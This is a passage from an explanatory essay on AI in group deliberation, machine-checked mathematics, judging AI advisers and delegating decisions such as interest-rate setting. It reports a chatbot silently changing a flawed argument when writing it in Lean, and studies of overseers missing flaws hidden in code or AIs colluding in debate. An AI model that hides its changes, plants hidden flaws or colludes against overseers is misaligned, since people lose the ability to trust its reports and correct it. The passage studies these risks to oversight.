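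The researchers compared the machine's first statements with those of human mediators, who were not professionals but could earn a large bonus for writing the statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time.

Participants' own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. The score rose by about eight points on average, the same as if one group in five had moved from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise in other groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

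However, the improvement may not depend on AI. Views converged by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement won, so consulting people privately and proposing a joint statement may matter more than who writes the statement.

The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

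Agreeing on a statement is also easier than agreeing on a policy. Anna and Ben could both endorse "The bank should take unemployment seriously while keeping inflation under control" and still vote differently. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from a critic named Volpe that aiming for consensus may conflict with what Habermas meant by deliberation.

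Arrow's theorem applies to the machine too. The machine can combine the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, which always produces a consistent ranking but lets a third option affect the order of the other two. For the shopkeepers, labourers and pensioners, the method would produce a tie.

AI's main advantage here may be speed. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys after people objected that the old ones might be unfair to the elderly and other groups. Public consultations with patients, doctors and others led to a formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years. AI could shorten such consultations by summarising thousands of opinions and showing people what each version of the formula would do. The researchers warn that statements written for very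 large groups might become bland, and that nobody could easily check whether they reflected what people had said.

### Discussions with and without a right answer

Later experiments put AI into live discussions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. There was a right answer, but each member saw only some of the facts, which favoured a different candidate for each person, so they had to share what they knew to find the best one. In some groups, a language model that had not been given the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and challenged early agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of these groups, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without the model.

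*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on a question of aims, in which 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities. The larger experiment compared two styles of AI help with none, and neither style significantly increased agreement. The tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison with the study of job candidates, and groups without AI already agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement.

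One style of AI help reduced the share of money given to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that when the AI repeated one member's unusual proposal in a summary, the others took it more seriously. Because the question had no right answer, people can see that the AI changed the result but can't measure whether it helped or harmed. Participants preferred having the AI, often because they felt it included everyone, although it did not make their contributions more equal.

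AI can also speak for people who are absent. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. The AI's contributions started new discussions, but participants found some of the contributions too general.

### Compromises that people missed

People with different aims can sometimes both gain from a trade they haven't noticed. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied a staged argument over a basketball shirt. The buyer wanted a refund, and buyer and seller had each posted a bad review of the other. Each side divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each issue mattered to them. The buyer, played by an AI, put 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping its review. Suppose a seller puts 50 on getting that review removed and 25 on avoiding the refund. If the seller pays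 the refund and the buyer removes the review, the buyer scores 57 and the seller 50, compared with 14 and 25 if neither gives way.

An AI mediator suggested significantly more trades than untrained human mediators did, and weak evidence suggested that it also helped the two sides gain more in total. Both kinds of mediator could see how the two sides had divided their points, whereas political opponents may hide what they would settle for. In another study, *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026), language models wrote compromises between opposing views, and people strongly preferred those by a model that had received feedback on how evenly it empathised with each side.

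A new option could also break the voting cycle. Suppose an AI designs a package with a small tax cut, a small food subsidy and a little debt reduction, and each group ranks it just below its first choice. The package then beats each of the three original policies by two to one. Finding such a package would be a real achievement, because the groups would not have to settle whose aims are right.

The result of a majority vote on how to divide a fixed sum among shopkeepers, labourers and pensioners may not last if each group cares only about its own share. An equal division loses to one that gives shopkeepers and labourers half each and pensioners nothing. That loses to one that gives shopkeepers 60 per cent and pensioners 40 per cent, since both get more. For any division, two of the groups can find another that they both prefer, and an AI could not invent a division that avoids this.

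### Remedies that people know but do not use

People sometimes know what would help and still do not do it, partly because those who would lose can block the change. Suppose a sugar tariff costs 100 million shoppers $10 each per year, or $1 billion in total, and earns 10,000 sugar growers $80,000 each, or $800 million in total. Removing it would create a net gain of $200 million a year, but few shoppers will campaign to save $10, while growers will fight hard to keep $80,000.

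Shoppers could pay the growers $800 million a year to accept the change and still be $200 million better off. Economists thought of such payments long ago, so a lack of ideas is not the main obstacle. Growers may fear that a later government will stop paying, and they have reason to exaggerate their losses. An AI could estimate the losses more accurately and design a payment that is hard to cancel, such as a lump sum paid before the tariff ends. The government would still have to persuade taxpayers to fund it.

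In other cases, everyone would gain if all acted together, but nobody gains by going first. Suppose ten countries fish the same sea. A country that reduces its catch loses 3 units of income, and the extra fish that survive are worth 1 unit to each of the ten countries. If it acts alone, it has a net loss of 2. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 3, so each is 7 better off. Giving every country a more intelligent adviser would not solve this, because each adviser could correctly point out that its country does better by letting the others reduce their catch.

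An AI could help by changing the choices the countries face. It might draft a treaty that takes effect only if all ten sign, so no country has to go first. A country could still gain 2 by cheating after the treaty began, but cheap satellite monitoring could expose the cheating, and the treaty could set a penalty larger than 2. Better still, an AI might invent a net that spares young fish and lowers the cost of protecting them from 3 to 0.8. Each country would then gain 0.2 by using the net, even if no other country did.

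Inventions and bargains like these are the best ways for intelligence to get past such obstacles without persuasion or force, but they do not work on everyone. A ruler who stays in power by giving import licences to his friends may refuse to end the system for any payment, because he can't be sure of receiving it once he has lost power. An AI could help his opponents persuade or remove him, but he could also use one to stay in power.

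## Handing a question over: checking the answer and deciding who acts on it

When a superhuman AI has an answer that people could not have found themselves, they need a reason to believe it and have to decide who will act on it before anyone does. How they can check the answer depends on the question. They can check a mathematical proof as soon as they have it, but they have to wait until next year to check a forecast of next year's inflation. They can never directly check a claim about what prices would be now if the central bank had raised its rate last spring.

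### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a shared border look the same. People had suspected this since 1852. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible.
2. This map must contain at least one arrangement of neighbouring countries from a list of nearly 2,000.
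3. Whichever arrangement it contains, there is a smaller map with a useful property: anyone who can colour the smaller map with four colours can also colour the original with four.
4. The smaller map does need only four colours, because the original was the smallest that needed five. The original therefore needs only four as well, which contradicts the first step.

A computer took more than 1,000 hours to work through the arrangements in the third step, and nobody could repeat that by hand. Some mathematicians were reluctant to accept a proof that no person had read in full. But people also miss errors when they read proofs. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the same theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error.

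In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the proof of the four-colour theorem that a proof checker had verified. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Someone who trusts the checker only needs to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. The programming language Lean has such a checker.

### A proof of 17 million lines

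Checkers can now handle proofs far longer than Appel and Haken's. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with the company's AI, Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof the next day.

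They had to make sure that Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis and not something that only resembles it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools found that his statement matched the one in the library. Several checkers then went through the steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why it helps to use more than one. Lean has had bugs, like any software, but a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language.

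None of this requires anyone to trust Claude, because the checkers should have rejected the proof if Claude had made a mistake or tried to deceive people. The checkers are much simpler than Claude and need no insight into prime numbers, so they could check proofs from an AI far more intelligent than any person in the same way. People still have to learn to understand the proof afterwards. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it, though one team has already compressed it to some 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

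### The 722 manuscripts

Many of the results in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 had no such certificate. The share of main results that came with a Lean proof was about 42 per cent according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and about a third according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Accounts differ on who found the problems. OpenAI said it found them in an internal audit,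 according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with spotting the error in the three withdrawn papers.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. Other mathematicians complained about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

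A result can be useful before anyone knows whether it is right. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had simplified his work. When 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relayed his comments in late November, nobody had finished checking the proof, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. If the proof contains a mistake, his work may inherit it, as two of the withdrawn papers inherited a mistake from the third.

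An AI can write results faster than people can check them. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 sets of results and said that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If 58 per cent of the sets lack a machine-checked proof and a specialist needs a month to check each one, checking them would take one person 18 years. Few people are qualified to check any given set.

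AI may close this gap by doing the translation into Lean. In September 2026, a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents needed 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November, Quanta Magazine reports, the company could do it in 30 hours. Machine checking can also make human mathematics more reliable. The startup Axiom Math says it found 96 small errors in 47 published papers when it translated the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages.

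### What a certificate covers

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down, with the speed growing without limit in a finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found such a breakdown. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the result in Lean.

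In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), later compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that the two contain different arguments. For example, one estimate in the written proof is stronger than the corresponding estimate in the code.

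They show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, but the right value is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the argument the user wanted to check is wrong.

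The Navier–Stokes theorem is probably correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who worked on the comparison, thinks the code describes a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians build on the argument they can read, which has no certificate.

A certificate also covers only the exact statement in the code. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another famous problem, this one from physics. When the Lean code came out, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the code establishes a weak kind of existence that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If the objection is right, the proof may be flawless, but it does not prove what OpenAI announced.

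This gap is wider for practical questions. A checker given a list of roads and prices could confirm that the relief agency has no cheaper delivery plan, but it could not detect that a bridge on the list has collapsed.

### Judging an adviser by its record

An AI that advises on interest rates cannot supply a proof, so a central bank would have to judge it largely by results. Suppose for simplicity that each decision is either right or wrong, and that the bank wants to tell an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who does no better than a coin toss. A common standard for such tests is to accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and to demand an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real one. This takes about 194 independent decisions:

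- An adviser who tosses a coin will be right 97 times out of 194 on average. It will be right at least 111 times, or at most 83 times, only about 5 per cent of the time.
- An adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time will average about 116, and will reach 111 about 80 per cent of the time.

At eight decisions a year, the bank would need 24 years to test the AI. By then the AI would be long obsolete, and the economy would have changed since much of the testing was done.

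A much better adviser could prove itself much sooner. One that was right 90 per cent of the time would have a good chance of getting at least 10 of its first 12 decisions right. A coin-tosser would do that only about 2 per cent of the time, so the bank could be fairly confident in the adviser after 18 months. But if superhuman AI were only slightly better than people at setting rates, people might never find out.

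The bank could learn faster by asking for more forecasts. An AI could predict prices, wages and jobs every month for every region, and give a probability each time. It could also advise 20 central banks at once, which would produce 160 decisions a year. But those decisions would not be independent. If the AI misjudges the effect of a jump in oil prices, it will be wrong about many countries at the same time, and the bank will learn only as much as it would from one mistake.

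In practice, the bank could score only the AI's forecasts, not whether each decision was right. An AI that forecasts very well may still be wrong about what a rate rise does, as in the earlier example of two economies with identical data.

### When no result will ever settle it

People can check only parts of a claim about what would have happened. Suppose the AI says that last spring's rate rise prevented a surge in inflation because it raised mortgage payments and households spent less. The central bank can look up mortgage payments and card spending. If neither changed, it should reject the explanation. If both changed as the AI described, the evidence supports the explanation but might also fit a rival one.

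People might also trust the AI because it has been right about other things, as patients trust a doctor who has been right before. This is reasonable when the new questions are like the old ones. However, developers can train and select an AI only on questions whose answers they can check, so it may have become very good at those questions but only sound convincing on the rest.

One safeguard is to mix in questions whose answers the examiners have and the AI does not. If the AI cannot tell which questions the examiners will mark, it has to treat them all alike. A central bank could ask about unpublished figures from its own surveys, but it could not use the effect of last spring's rate rise as a test, because no examiner knows what that effect was.

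### How a weaker judge can check a stronger reasoner

A judge can sometimes verify a claim that she could never have worked out herself. Suppose a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a friend insists that they are different. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A friend who can see the colours will always answer correctly. After 20 correct answers in a row, she is convinced that the balls differ, even though they still look identical to her, because a friend who was guessing would get that far only about once in a million attempts.

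Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that a checker limited to polynomial time can use random questions to verify the solution of any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it might take exponential time.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related method, debate, in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose the judge wants to know how much grain there is in 1,024 warehouses but has no time to add up the records:

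1. The first AI claims a total of 50,000 tonnes, and the second says that this is wrong.
2. The first AI has to give a separate total for each half of the warehouses, and the two must add up to 50,000. If 50,000 is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too.
3. The second AI picks a half that it says is wrong, and the first has to split that half in the same way.
4. After ten splits, they are arguing about a single warehouse. The judge looks up its record and sees who is right.

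The judge checks only one of the 1,024 records, but that is enough to catch a false total from the first AI as long as its opponent is able and willing to find the error. If the two AIs secretly cooperated or shared a blind spot, the judge would learn nothing.

Experiments suggest that debate between AIs can help people judge answers, at least on questions where the evidence exists. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debating AIs could read, though the AIs could show them verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people assess disputed claims about COVID-19, and found that debates between two AIs improved accuracy by 10 per cent compared with advice from a single AI.

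How well a weaker AI model can oversee a stronger one depends heavily on the gap in ability between them. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated the success rate by having models of different strengths play games in which one tried to catch the other out. They used a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about ten points out of every eleven. Oversight succeeded in an estimated 51.7 per cent of cases in a debating game, but in only 10 per cent when the overseer had to spot a flaw that the other model had hidden in computer code. The rates fell further when the models being overseen were stronger still. These estimates come from a few artificial games, so they are a reason for caution but don't predict how often oversight would succeed in practice.

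Debate is also weakest where people lack facts, which is often where they most want help. The warehouse debate works because it ends with a record that the judge can look up. If the warehouse keeper has lied, the debate will reach the wrong answer however well both AIs argue. A debate about last spring's rate rise might come down to whether households would otherwise have spent 2 per cent more, which no record shows. If one AI argued that rate rises have no effect and the other that they have a large one, every available figure could fit both accounts, and the judge would end up choosing the better speaker.

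### What central banks do with AI now

Central banks already use AI, though mostly for questions whose answers will become known in time. *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (Cingari, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank has used a machine-learning model in preparing its rate decisions since the end of 2022. The model takes in about 60 indicators of prices, costs, economic activity and financial conditions, and staff update it several times a quarter.

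In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the ECB's model showed a risk that core inflation would be higher than officials expected. Core inflation usually leaves out food and energy, whose prices vary most. It was about 0.2 percentage points above the official projections. This is encouraging, but a coin toss would also get the direction right twice in a row a quarter of the time.

*Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Bank of Canada uses AI to extract information from sources that older methods could not handle. Its researchers have tracked businesses opening and closing through Google Maps, estimated current growth from payments data, and measured how markets respond to the emotion in the Fed chair's voice. Tools like these reduce the problem of missing facts by showing the bank current conditions instead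 of last quarter's.

In 2025, Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair simulated a Fed meeting by having language models imitate the members of its rate-setting committee. A good imitation could help a trader guess how the committee will vote, but it would not show the committee how its vote will affect prices. Even a model that perfectly imitated all 12 members would reproduce their mistakes about the economy.

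AI is giving central banks better tools, but it may also be making their job harder. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* describes a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They point out that the AI boom raises demand now, through spending on data centres, and may raise supply later, through higher productivity. A central bank that overestimates the rise in supply could leave interest rates too low and cause inflation. Data from the years before the boom give a forecasting model little basis for estimating these effects.

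In all of these uses, the AI advises and people decide, which is the first degree of handing over. Chapman and colleagues want to keep people in charge of the results. They warn that complex models are opaque, that staff may rely on them too much, and that either problem could damage public trust. They also note that developers keep changing the data AI tools learn from, so a bank may be unable to reproduce last year's analysis.

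### Experts whom people cannot check

People regularly act on advice they cannot check, which is one reply to the objection that they should not hand important questions to an AI unless they can check its answers. Few patients can judge a surgeon's plan, and few voters can judge a central bank's forecast. If people had to verify everything themselves, they would have to do without most of what others know.

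This is a good reply, but people rarely trust experts blindly. A patient who cannot judge a surgeon knows that other surgeons can, that the hospital records who survives, and that a court can punish negligence. A superhuman AI could also have a track record, but no human peers could follow its reasoning, so proof checkers, debates and other AIs would have to catch its mistakes. A second AI's advice is less useful if it learned from the same data as the first. A bank would do better to consult systems from different companies and examine most closely the cases where they disagree.

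Someone also has to answer for the decision. A parliament can summon the head of a central bank, ask why she raised rates, and refuse to reappoint her. If she replies that the AI recommended it, she is still responsible, since she chose to follow the AI and can explain how the bank had tested it. She would find it much harder to justify her decision if the bank couldn't examine the AI and only the company that sells it knew how it works.

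Besides who answers for a decision, which is a matter of accountability, there is the question of who had the right to make it, which is a matter of legitimacy. Even if an AI would set interest rates better than any committee by everyone's standards, citizens could still object if nobody had asked them. But parliaments already give this power to unelected officials, usually with a goal such as low inflation. A parliament would have as much right to give it to an AI by the same kind of law, provided that the parliament set the aims and could take the power back.

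Whether it could take the power back would depend on whether anyone still knew how to set rates. Skills can fade quickly. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies found that, when doctors worked without it, the share of patients in whom they detected precancerous growths fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI arrived to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not an experiment, so something else may explain the drop, but it is a large one for a period of months.

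Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, but this seldom matters because satellite navigation is cheap and reliable. Losing a skill does matter when people need it to notice that the machine has gone wrong. A central bank could protect its committee's judgement by having members write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's, and by occasionally meeting without the AI. Those meetings would probably produce slightly worse decisions, which the bank would have to accept to preserve the committee's judgement.

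Dependence on a company is another risk. The Leiden Declaration, which a group of mathematicians published in June 2026, lists dependence on closed commercial systems and loss of research autonomy among the dangers of AI, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A mathematician who loses access to a company's model can still use its published proofs, but a central bank that lost access the day before a meeting would have to rely on earlier advice and a committee that was out of practice.

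### Advising, drafting and deciding

Letting an AI advise requires less evidence than letting it decide, because people can ignore bad advice. After a year of good forecasts, a rate-setter could reasonably listen to an AI as she would to a promising new member of staff, long before anyone could show that its judgement was better than hers.

An AI that drafts the plan has more influence than this suggests, because the committee will spend most of its time on the draft. Suppose the AI considers 50 possible paths for interest rates and submits one. The members can reject it, but they may never learn that another path would have saved 100,000 jobs while raising inflation slightly. Ben, who cares more about jobs than Anna does, would have wanted to see that path. The committee could ask for several drafts with different aims, and for the AI's best case against each.

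Letting the AI decide and act makes most sense when delay would do harm, people can quickly spot and undo mistakes, and they agree on the aim. Rerouting grain lorries during a flood meets all these conditions. Roads might be under water before a manager approved each change, and if the AI sends a lorry the wrong way, the driver will report it within hours. The agency could set limits in advance, such as a budget and a minimum delivery to each town. The AI could decide just as quickly how to divide too little grain between two towns, but people disagree about the aim there, so they should set the rule themselves and let the AI apply it.

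Setting interest rates meets almost none of the conditions. Mistakes take months or years to appear, nobody can undo the unemployment they cause, and people disagree about how to weigh jobs against prices. Speed matters little too, because a committee that meets every six weeks has time to think. An AI might resist political pressure better than officials do, but a government that wanted lower rates before an election could pressure whoever maintained the AI. Speed matters more in a bank run, when customers can withdraw billions in an afternoon. A central bank might let an AI make emergency loans up to a fixed limit while the bank called the committee together.

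The three degrees can also merge in practice. If a committee has followed its AI's advice at every meeting for ten years, the AI is setting the rate, even if the law gives that power to the committee. A committee that sometimes overrules the AI still may not be improving the decisions. If it overrules the AI 20 times, each time on a choice between two options of which exactly one is right, it has helped only if it was right more than 10 times. An agency could check this in a week for lorry routes, but a committee setting interest rates would need to know what would have happened if it had followed the AI's advice at those 20 meetings.
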